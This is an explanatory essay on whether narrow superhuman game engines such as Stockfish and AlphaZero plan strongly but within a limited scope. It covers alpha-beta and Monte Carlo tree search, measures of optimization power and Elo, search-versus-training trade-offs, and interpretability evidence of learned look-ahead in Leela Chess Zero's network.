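# Superhuman search and optimization in narrow domains: does a narrow domain limit planning, or only where it is applied?

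## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Some AI systems outperform every person at one kind of task and can do nothing else. Chess engines are the oldest well-known example. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and no human player can now match Stockfish, a free engine that runs on a laptop. Later examples from the laboratory DeepMind are AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaDev, which found faster ways to sort short lists. These are narrow systems, each built or trained for a single domain (AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each game). A general model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, learns from broad data, and people can use it for tasks in many domains.

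To choose a good chess move, a player has to work out the opponent's possible replies, the moves that could follow each one, and so on for many moves. Stockfish does this better than any person, but it cannot plan a walk to the shop, which an eight-year-old can do. It could be a weak planner that is good at one game, or a strong planner that is applied only to chess. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, leans towards the second view when he writes that "a chess program plans very well and cannot remember at all". He is arguing that AI abilities vary too much across kinds of thinking to fit on a single scale of intelligence. But "plans very well" could mean very well at chess or very well in general, and which is true affects what such a system would do if somebody gave it more to work with.

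### The parts of a domain

A domain consists of the situations a system works with, the actions available to it, the rules for how situations change, and its objective. A simulator supplies the planner with the rules of change, either as exact rules or as a learned model of what follows from an action. An evaluator scores the results. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, chose chess as a starting point for machine reasoning partly because its allowed moves and final goal are sharply defined. Few everyday tasks have such clearly defined actions and goals.

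| Part | Chess | A walk to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | Where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves | Streets, traffic, weather, opening hours, and whatever else turns out to matter |
| Actions | About 30 legal moves in a typical position | Walking, waiting, asking the way, taking the bus instead |
| Simulator | The rules, which are exact and complete | Memory and maps, which are neither |
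| Objective | Checkmate | Milk in the fridge before dinner, and no accident on the way |
| Evaluator | The result at the end of the game, an estimate before then | The walker's own judgement |

A narrow domain can be large. Shannon estimated that chess has roughly 10^43 possible positions. Chess is narrow because a few facts describe each position completely: the placement of the pieces, the side to move, whether kings and rooks have moved, the last move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. (Shannon left out the rule about repeated positions for simplicity.) The description includes nothing outside the game, and every legal move leads to another chess position.

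Chess shows how an objective can differ from the evaluator used to pursue it. In principle, a machine could evaluate any position exactly, as +1 if won, 0 if drawn and −1 if lost, by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Shannon estimated that this means about 10^120 lines from the opening position, so a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. He therefore proposed estimating a position's value by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. He also warned that any such principle probably has counterexamples. Modern engines use far better estimates, but these can still be wrong. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes drawn positions in which Stockfish gave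 one side credit for an advantage in pieces. So "better than any person" describes an engine's play over whole games and does not hold for every position.

### Search, planning and prediction

Search means generating candidate options, scoring them and keeping the best. Someone who tries several arrangements of suitcases in a car boot and keeps the one that leaves the most room is searching. They score only the final arrangement, so the order in which the suitcases go in may not matter. Russell's description of search covers both this case (he speaks of "configurations of complex objects", with protein design among his examples) and search through sequences of future actions, such as finding a route for satellite navigation.

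Planning is search over sequences of actions, using predictions of what each action leads to. Shannon gives a small example with an opponent. White has three possible moves, and Black has three possible replies to each, which makes nine positions, each with an estimated value for White. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each White move is worth the lowest of the three values that can follow it. The three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first. One of the other moves might lead to a very good position if Black blundered, but that does not count in its favour. Searching further ahead repeats this process, taking the highest value on White's turns and the lowest on Black's.

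Predicting an outcome doesn't involve choosing an action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* uses the sum of a dozen dice to illustrate two kinds of predictive model. One lists every possible total with its probability, and the other produces one total at random, with the right frequencies. Planning needs such predictions, and Sutton and Barto define it as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy (a rule for choosing actions) for "interacting with the modeled environment".

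The word "modeled" is important there, as two of their maze experiments show. In the first, an agent had to cross a maze of 47 squares, and between real steps it could practise on simulated ones drawn from its own record of the maze. Without simulated steps, it took about 25 trips to find a near-optimal route. With five simulated steps per real step it took about five trips, and with fifty it took three, because planning made much better use of the same experience. In the other experiment, Sutton and Barto opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps, when the agents had settled on a longer path. Two of the three agents never found it. Their models contained no shortcut, so more planning made them less likely to leave the longer path and discover one. The agent that did find it received a bonus for retrying actions it had not taken for a while.

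This was a fault in the simulator, since the agents could represent the squares where the shortcut lay. A chess engine is a more extreme case because it has no model of the street at all. In both cases, extra computation improves the plan within the modelled world but does little to correct or enlarge the model.

### How strong is a planner?

Planning strength is how good a planner's outcomes are within its domain, compared with a stated baseline. Planning scope is the range of situations and actions that the planner can represent and choose among. Strength is easier to quantify than scope, and there are two common ways to do it.

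Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a general one. Rank all possible outcomes from worst to best by the planner's own preferences. Count those at least as good as the outcome it reached, and divide by the total. The smaller this share, the smaller the target that the planner hit. Optimization power is the share expressed in bits:

optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

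If only 1 outcome in 1,024 is as good or better, the figure is 10 bits, because each bit halves the share and ten halvings give 1 in 1,024. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, gives a smaller example, in which reaching the second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits because two of the eight, or one quarter, are at least as good. A one-in-a-million result comes to 19.9 bits.

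The figure depends heavily on which outcomes are counted. Suppose a program must name the smallest prime number above a million. The right answer counts as about 30 bits if the possible answers are the whole numbers from there up to a billion, and about 40 bits if they run up to a trillion, although the program does the same work in both cases. Yudkowsky points out a similar problem in chess. Deep Blue's programmers built it in a single effort, but the program had to optimize each game afresh, so the total depends on whether one counts the program or its games.

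The number of bits also depends on the baseline. Counting outcomes equally assumes that each would be equally likely without the planner. In a position with 30 legal moves and one best move, finding that move is worth 4.9 bits against a player who moves at random, but only 1 bit against a club player who would find it half the time. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this by weighting outcomes by their "unoptimized probabilities", the probabilities they would have if nothing were optimizing. Someone has to specify those probabilities, and *How to measure optimisation power* says it is unclear what a million random tries would consist of. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible baseline has to change with the surroundings. The commenter suspects that working out the right baseline is most of the problem.

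These objections seem correct, and they limit which comparisons are useful. We can ask which of two planners does better in the same domain against the same baseline, but it makes little sense to ask whether Stockfish exerts more bits on a chess game than a person exerts on planning a holiday. Yudkowsky accepts that the measure can't be calculated exactly for most real problems and treats it as an ideal to approximate. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so by his definition a chess engine can have plenty of optimization power and very little intelligence.

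Games allow a more practical measure, the Elo rating, in which the baseline is simply the other players. Each player has a number, and the difference D between two players' numbers predicts the stronger one's expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With D = 200, the power of ten is about 0.316 and the expected score is 0.76. With D = 800, the power of ten is 0.01 and the expected score is 0.99, for example 98 wins and 2 draws in 100 games. Ratings come from results within one pool of players, so the rating of an engine that has played only other engines is not directly comparable with a grandmaster's.

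Elo ratings also ignore how the winner wins, but they do capture who is likely to win, which is easier to predict. The page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Stockfish 17. Predicting its moves would take a player at least as good as the engine, but anybody can predict that it will beat a human opponent. The rating contains no information about scope, so an engine can gain another 200 points without becoming any more able to plan outside chess.

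### The strength reading and the scope reading

On the strength reading, a narrow domain makes the planning itself weaker, because good planning draws on broad knowledge of how things work. A system that has only dealt with one small, tidy world would be a shallow planner, even if that world is too tidy to reveal the weakness. On the scope reading, a narrow domain limits only where the system can plan. The engine's planning on the board would be as real and as strong as it looks, but the engine would not plan anywhere else.

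If the strength reading is right, systems with wider experience should tend to beat specialists at the specialists' own tasks, given similar resources, and methods that work in tidy domains should stall in messier ones. If the scope reading is right, specialists should do about as well as broader systems at those tasks, and the same method should become strong in a new domain once someone supplies the new situations, actions, simulator and evaluator. Superhuman chess refutes the bluntest form of the strength reading, that no narrow system can plan well. A subtler form could still be true, because human players are only one baseline and chess is an unusually convenient domain. Domains also differ in how much planning can achieve, so a poor result may reflect the domain rather than the planner. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted, skill is useless at fair roulette, helps slightly at blackjack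 and matters a great deal in chess and Go.

The answer also depends on where an engine's strength comes from. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took the success of a DeepMind Go program, which learned by playing itself and had a simpler design than its predecessor, as some evidence for his side of an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had doubted that general design matters much compared with accumulated domain knowledge and specially built components. Much of a planner's strength should carry over to new domains if Yudkowsky is right, but people will have to rebuild most of it for each domain if Hanson is.

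People who study AI risk disagree over the readings because each reading implies a different reason why a chess engine is harmless. *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that a chess program can be described as "trying to win" only within the set of valid chess moves, and that nothing in its training would make that description apply in the real world. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of AI takeover, replied that chess systems do pursue goals and are safe because they have so few possible outputs that a person could list and check them all, which nobody can do for a general system.

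## How do chess and Go engines reach superhuman play?

A chess or Go engine cannot follow every line of play to the end, so its strength depends on how it searches and how accurately its evaluator scores the positions where the search stops. Stockfish uses an evaluator that needs little compute and searches an enormous number of positions. AlphaZero used an evaluator that needed far more compute and searched about a thousandth as many. Examining the parts of each design helps separate the strength that comes from knowledge of one game from the strength that comes from methods usable in others.

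### Alpha-beta search

Shannon's procedure, which takes the highest value on White's turns and the lowest on Black's, is called minimax. Alpha-beta search chooses the same move but skips replies that cannot affect the choice. Suppose again that White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the engine scores the replies from left to right.

| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Value for White |
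|---|---|---|
| First | +3, +1, +5 | +1 |
| Second | −2, skipped, skipped | −2 at most |
| Third | +4, −6, skipped | −6 at most |

The first move is worth +1, since Black would pick the reply that holds White to that score. The first reply to the second move gives −2, so that move is worth −2 at most. White can already get +1, so the engine skips the other two replies. It drops the third move after two replies for the same reason. It has scored six positions instead of nine, and in a deeper search, skipping a reply would also skip all the moves that could follow it. The name comes from two limits that the search tracks. Alpha is the score that White can already guarantee, and beta is the score to which Black can already hold White.

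How many positions the engine can skip depends on the order in which it searches the moves. Suppose the second and third moves are really worth −7 and −6. If the engine had searched the second move first, then the third, and the best one last, it would have had to score all nine positions, because no earlier move would have been good enough to justify a cut. With b moves in each position and a search d moves deep, minimax scores b^d positions. Alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores only about 2 × b^(d/2) when d is even. For 30 moves and a depth of eight, that is 1.6 million positions instead of 656 billion. An engine scoring 60 million positions a second would finish in a fraction of a second instead of three hours.

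Much of Stockfish's code therefore estimates which moves are worth trying first. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, describes how the Stockfish of that time did this. The engine runs a shallow search, uses the result to order the moves for a slightly deeper one, and repeats. It gives priority to promising captures, and it keeps a large table of positions it has already scored so that it doesn't repeat the work when a different sequence of moves leads to the same position.

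Stockfish also uses shortcuts that, unlike pure alpha-beta cuts, can go wrong. In one, the engine supposes that a player skips a turn. If the position is still good enough to justify a cut, the engine assumes that a real move would be at least as good and stops searching there. This assumption is nearly always right in chess, but in some endgames every available move makes the player's position worse, so the engine needs extra rules to recognise them. Other rules make it search deeper after a check and less deeply on moves that come late in the ordering. Before scoring a position, it plays out any unfinished exchange of pieces, because a count taken halfway through is misleading. Alpha-beta itself works for any two-player game of this type, but many of these refinements apply only to chess or similar games.

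### Stockfish's evaluator

In 2017, Stockfish scored a position with an elaborate version of Shannon's piece count. Programmers chose features such as pawn structure and king safety and gave each a weight, and the engine added them up. In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network called an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a type Yu Nasu had invented in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

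A large neural network is too slow to run at every position in a search that visits millions of them a second. An NNUE network takes in a long list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a white knight stands on a particular square. For each true fact, the first layer adds a stored column of numbers to a running total. An ordinary move changes only a few facts, so the engine updates the total by subtracting the columns that no longer apply and adding the new ones. The remaining layers are small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

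Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 Elo points stronger than its predecessor. The search was still alpha-beta, so most of that gain probably came from better scores at the ends of the lines. Stockfish's developers removed the handmade evaluation in version 16.1. For version 19, released in September 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions. According to the release notes, all of the scores for those positions came from a strong network belonging to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's published method. Stockfish, once a purely handmade rival to AlphaZero, therefore now learns part of its chess from AlphaZero's successor.

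Volunteers at the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) play engines against one another and publish the results. On the blitz list that CCRL (2026) computed in May, where each side has two minutes plus one second a move, Stockfish 17.1 came first with 3792 ± 10 points. Torch was second with 3785 ± 14, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Stockfish scored 62.2% of the available points and drew 74.8% of its 3,086 games, which implies that it lost about 0.4% of them, or roughly a dozen.

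On CCRL's slower list, with 40 moves in 15 minutes, Stockfish was rated about 3650 in November 2026. Each list has its own scale, so the lower number does not mean that Stockfish plays worse with more time. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 points in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. That was 8 points behind the engine Reckless, a difference within the margin of error.

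ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) listed Magnus Carlsen as the top human player in December, with a rating of 2804. Stockfish's ratings are 850 to 1,300 points higher, depending on the list, but this gap is a rough guide at best because engines and humans are rated in separate pools.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Alpha-beta worked much less well in Go, where players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. A typical position offers a couple of hundred moves, and nobody found a simple count that shows who is ahead. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol four games to one, using neural networks that had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone. At the end of 2017, AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

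AlphaZero has one network with two outputs. Given a position, the policy output assigns each legal move a probability, P, of being the move to play. The value output is a single number, v, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), that estimates the result for the player to move. Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of positions, adding about one position per simulation. Each simulation runs as follows.

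1. Selection: starting from the current position, the search follows the move with the highest score under the rule below, then does the same in the position that results, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that position, and the network supplies a value for it and a probability for each of its moves. If the game is over there, the rules supply the exact result instead.
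3. Backup: it carries the value back along the path, reversing the sign at each step because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Every move on the path gains one visit, and the search updates the move's average value.

The selection rule gives each move this score:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found so far after the move, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position it starts from, and c sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the move gets more visits. In AlphaZero, c rises slowly with N, but this example fixes it at 1.5 for simplicity. The position has 100 visits, so √N is 10.

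| Move | P | n | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.11 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.15 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 10 / 20 = 0.225 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 0.75 | 0.55 |

The search visits C again, although C has the lowest average and the network gave it only one chance in ten. A single poor result is weak evidence, and a second visit takes little compute. Suppose the new visit returns −0.3. C's average falls to −0.25, its exploration term drops to about 0.50 because n is now 2, and its score of 0.25 puts it behind B. If the visit had returned +0.6, the average would have risen to 0.2 and the score to 0.70, and the search would have visited C again next. A neglected move can therefore quickly receive many visits if it proves to be good.

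When the time is up, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In the example that would be A, even though B has a slightly better average. The visit count is more reliable because a high average can come from a few lucky estimates. Visit counts also come to reflect the averages as the search continues. If the averages for A and B stayed the same and C's stayed at −0.25, B would overtake A after about 230 more visits, and AlphaZero would then play B instead of A, the move the network initially ranked first.

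Averaging is the main difference between AlphaZero's search and alpha-beta. A neural network occasionally misjudges a position badly. Alpha-beta passes the best available score up the tree, so one overly optimistic estimate can reach the top and decide the move. Silver and colleagues suggested in their 2017 paper that AlphaZero's search is less vulnerable because averaging over many positions tends to cancel out errors in both directions. They offered this to explain why neural networks had previously done poorly inside alpha-beta programs. The explanation must be incomplete, because Stockfish now gets excellent results from a network inside an alpha-beta search.

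### How the network learns

AlphaZero's network started with random weights. In training, AlphaZero played both sides of millions of games, running a search of 800 simulations before every move. To vary the games, it chose each move with probability proportional to the number of times the search had visited it, and its designers added random noise to the policy's probabilities.

Each position from these games provides two lessons. One is the final result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. The other is the share of visits that each move received from the search, written π. Training adjusts the network's settings θ to make the following loss as small as possible:

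loss = (z − v)² − Σ π · log P + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.64. The second term, a sum over all the moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. The third term, scaled by a small constant λ, discourages extreme settings.

In the example above, the network gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search divided its 100 visits in shares of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, the second term is 0.66, and it would fall to 0.54 if the network matched the search exactly. Training reduces this term by moving the network's probabilities towards the search's shares. The next search in a similar position then starts from better probabilities and reaches further with the same 800 simulations, which produces a better training target.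 AlphaZero needs no human games because the network can learn from the search, which plays slightly better than the network alone.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full account of AlphaZero a year after the first paper, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They trained a separate network for each game, for about 9 hours in chess, 12 hours in shogi and 13 days in Go. In test games at one second a move, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 4 hours of training. These short training times relied on some 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the training games, so nine hours of chess used about 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on a single chip.

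AlphaZero's designers gave it some knowledge of each game, though less than earlier engines had. They supplied the exact rules, which the search uses as its simulator. They also matched the network's inputs and outputs to the board, set the amount of exploration noise according to the typical number of legal moves, and counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws. Nearly everything else was the same for chess, shogi and Go, including the network architecture and most settings. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetry of the Go board under rotation and reflection to get eight training positions from every one played. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, because chess lacks it (pawns only move forwards), but it still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

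This bears on the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson about general design and accumulated knowledge. The learning method and the search moved between three quite different games with very little adjustment, which supports Yudkowsky. The trained networks did not move at all, and each had to acquire its knowledge of the game from nothing. Hanson's point survives in that form, although it took hours or days of computing to build up what had taken chess programmers decades. (All three are board games with exact rules and no hidden information, so success there leaves open how well the method does outside games.)

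### The matches against Stockfish, Elmo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind published two sets of AlphaZero matches. In the first, from 2017, each program had one minute per move. AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo, the champion shogi program. In Go, it won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

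Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that Pineta copied from Chess.com in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. He pointed out that Stockfish normally decides when a position deserves extra time, so a fixed minute per move made a carefully developed part of the engine useless. The version was a year old, and it ran with far more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested. He also thought its table of stored positions was much too small, which is consistent with the match settings. Stockfish had one gigabyte for the table and searched 70 million positions a second, so by the end of a one-minute search it had about a quarter of a byte for each position visited.

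The matches published in 2018 addressed most of this. Each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and could divide that time freely among its moves. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading computer chess tournament. It had 32 gigabytes of memory for its table, and AlphaZero used four of Google's chips.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Positions per second, AlphaZero | Positions per second, opponent |
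|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 champion version | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 champion version | Won 91.2% of games | 60,000 | 25 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Won 61% of games | Not reported | Not reported |

Silver and colleagues ran extra chess matches to address specific doubts. AlphaZero beat the latest development version of Stockfish at the time, from January 2018, and a version with a strong library of prepared openings. It also won matches that began from the starting positions used in the 2016 championship and from the openings most popular among human players. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, the result against the newer version was almost identical to the result of the main match.

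These matches show that AlphaZero was the stronger player at the time, on the hardware provided. The first match seems to have overstated its lead, though. A score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, while the 57.5% of the larger match corresponds to about 52. AlphaZero had also changed slightly between the two matches, so the match conditions may not account for the whole difference. The complaint about unequal hardware is hard to resolve because the two programs need different kinds of chip. Stockfish could not have used AlphaZero's hardware, and AlphaZero would have been very slow on Stockfish's.

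AlphaZero's lead of 52 points is also small compared with Stockfish's later gains. Stockfish's developers rated version 11, the last without a neural network, 150 points above the version AlphaZero beat. Gains measured against an engine's own earlier versions are often smaller against other opponents, but even half of this one would have exceeded AlphaZero's lead. Leela Chess Zero, which uses AlphaZero's design, beat Stockfish in two finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and 2020, but Stockfish has won every final since. AlphaZero's victory therefore doesn't show that its kind of search is better than alpha-beta at chess. For the question of what carries over, the more important result is that a general learning method can equal decades of specialised work on a game.

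### How much does search add?

AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish and won, so the number of positions searched is by itself a poor measure of planning strength. A more accurate evaluator makes each position more informative, and better move suggestions keep the search away from moves that don't matter. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the rematch, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report that a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a traditional engine tens of millions. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, and so about a ten-thousandth as many positions. Against Elmo, it won 46% of its games with a hundredth of the time.

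The engines still need search. The clearest measurement comes from the 2017 paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, which reports AlphaGo Zero's rating with and without it. Without search, the program played the move to which its trained network gave the highest probability, and its rating was 3,055. With search, its rating was 5,185. On the same scale, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui was rated 3,144, and the version that had beaten Lee Sedol was rated 3,739. The network alone was thus slightly weaker than a program that could beat a professional, and nearly 700 points weaker than one that had beaten one of the world's best players. With search, AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 1,400 points above both.

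The difference is 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the network without search would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Nobody could check a figure like that directly, and it depends on chains of results between players of intermediate strength, but a much smaller gap would still be decisive. (In chess, some later networks play at grandmaster level without searching at all.)

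The first 3,055 points also depend partly on search, because the network learned by imitating millions of searches and the test removed search only from the final play. Search contributes in training, where it produces the examples the network learns from, and again in play, where it improves on the network's judgement of the current position.

If both kinds of computation build strength, more of one should be able to make up for less of the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, where two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides of the board. Hex has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size, and a program already plays it perfectly on boards of up to nine by nine, so ratings can be measured against perfect play. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes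 on boards from three by three to nine by nine, saved copies at intervals during training, and had the copies play each other.

In the main experiment, the search tree always had 64 positions and only the training varied. Over the range in which players were improving, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's training computation won roughly two games in three. Jones noticed that the odds are the same when two players draw random numbers, one draws twice as many as the other, and the highest number wins. He suggested that each player may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its computation, and that the better pick wins. But he called the matching odds a coincidence until someone finds them in other games.

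Jones then took networks trained on the nine-by-nine board and varied the size of the search during play from one position to 512. Larger searches made the same network substantially stronger, up to a ceiling. Comparing players of equal strength, he found that each tenfold increase in training computation could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search, until the search was down to one position. For example, a network that needs to search 150 positions to reach some level would need to search only about 10 after ten times the training.

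Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training, and he suggested a reason why the rates came out so close. A search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions it might meet. Training is also done once, while search is repeated at every move, so heavy training makes more sense for a program that will play millions of games.

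The exact rate of 10 to 15 may well be specific to Hex, because the boards were small, the best players were already close to perfect, and Jones tested no other game. The steady gains from training look more general. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work by Neumann and Gros, who found that strength grew similarly with training computation in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

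Jones's figures also show how much more training the same method needs in a harder domain. Each extra row and column of the Hex board multiplied the training needed for perfect play by about seven, so a nine-by-nine board took more than 100,000 times as much as a three-by-three board. The growth was smooth enough that results on the small boards predicted those on the large ones. The method kept working as the boards got harder, although every board was still Hex, with the same exact rules and the same way to win.

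## Do the engines' neural networks plan, or only recognise patterns?

AlphaGo Zero lost 2,130 rating points when its network had to choose moves without the search. The rest of its strength can be credited to pattern recognition only if the network itself does no planning. If a network can learn to work through future moves within its own calculations, switching off the search removes only the planning that programmers wrote. In that case, checking a system's code for a search procedure would not be enough to tell whether it plans.

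A chess network turns a position into a choice of move through a fixed number of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the previous layer. Nothing in the design lists moves or replies, but later layers can build on earlier ones, so training could produce a calculation that works through a short line of play. Researchers distinguish look-ahead, in which a future move affects the choice of the present one, from search, which also compares alternatives. There is good evidence that networks learn look-ahead, at least in some positions, and weaker evidence that they learn search.

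### Strong chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million adjustable parameters to predict Stockfish's judgements. They took positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and gave Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The network learned from the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network scores every legal move and the program picks the highest. This is still search in the broad sense, but it looks only one move ahead and does not examine the opponent's replies.

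In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues count as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if it matched the whole sequence of correct moves. Memorisation can't explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, in which the versions of AlphaZero and Leela without tree search used their value networks to score the position after each legal move.

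| Player | Tree search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

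The network almost matched AlphaZero's full program on puzzles, but its rating was 412 points below that of the Stockfish version used to produce its training data. By the Elo formula, it would score about 9% against that version. Its Lichess rating against other programs was 2299, nearly 600 points lower than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for this gap: people often resign lost games and programs don't; the two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable; and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

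Another weakness looks like the lack of a plan. When several moves all lead to a forced win, the network scores them all near 100%. It has no record of its earlier choices, so it can switch from one winning plan to another between turns and sometimes fail to win. To work around this, Ruoss and colleagues played Stockfish's choice whenever the network's five best moves all scored above 99%. The rating of 2895 therefore includes a little help, in games that were nearly won, from an engine that searches. The network also receives no earlier positions as input, so it cannot predict a draw by repetition.

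Other networks are stronger without search than those of Ruoss and colleagues. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes networks designed for playing strength rather than to imitate Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the ones similar in size to theirs play better with less computation.

None of these results shows how a network arrives at its moves. Ruoss and colleagues found one hint when they varied the number of layers in a small network while keeping the number of parameters the same. The network solved 54.7% of the puzzles with two layers and 81.3% with sixteen, but did no better with thirty-two. This would make sense if the layers carried out successive steps of a calculation, but deeper networks are often better at recognising patterns too.

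### Look-ahead in Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined Leela's policy network without the tree search that Leela normally uses with it. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test one square at a time.

The test positions had to be hard to judge at a glance. Of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, about 22,500 qualified because the main Leela network solved them and a smaller one did not. In one of these, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

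Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one run of the network into another. Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each position, for example by removing a piece, in a way that greatly affected the main network's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran the main network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from its run on the altered position. If this made the correct move much less likely, that square had held information the network needed.

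They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

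Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. The strength of this connection is one of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, and setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other parts of the network follow the pattern of a knight's, bishop's or rook's moves. When they stopped these parts from passing on what the piece could do after its third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

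The last test used a probe, a small separate model trained to read one fact from a network's activations. It predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, but together with the patching results, it is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one.

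That case covers a set of selected puzzles. In 83% of them, the opponent replied by moving to the square that the first move had just reached, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. This happened in only 47% of the original collection, and the results were weaker in puzzles without such a reply. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares different lines.

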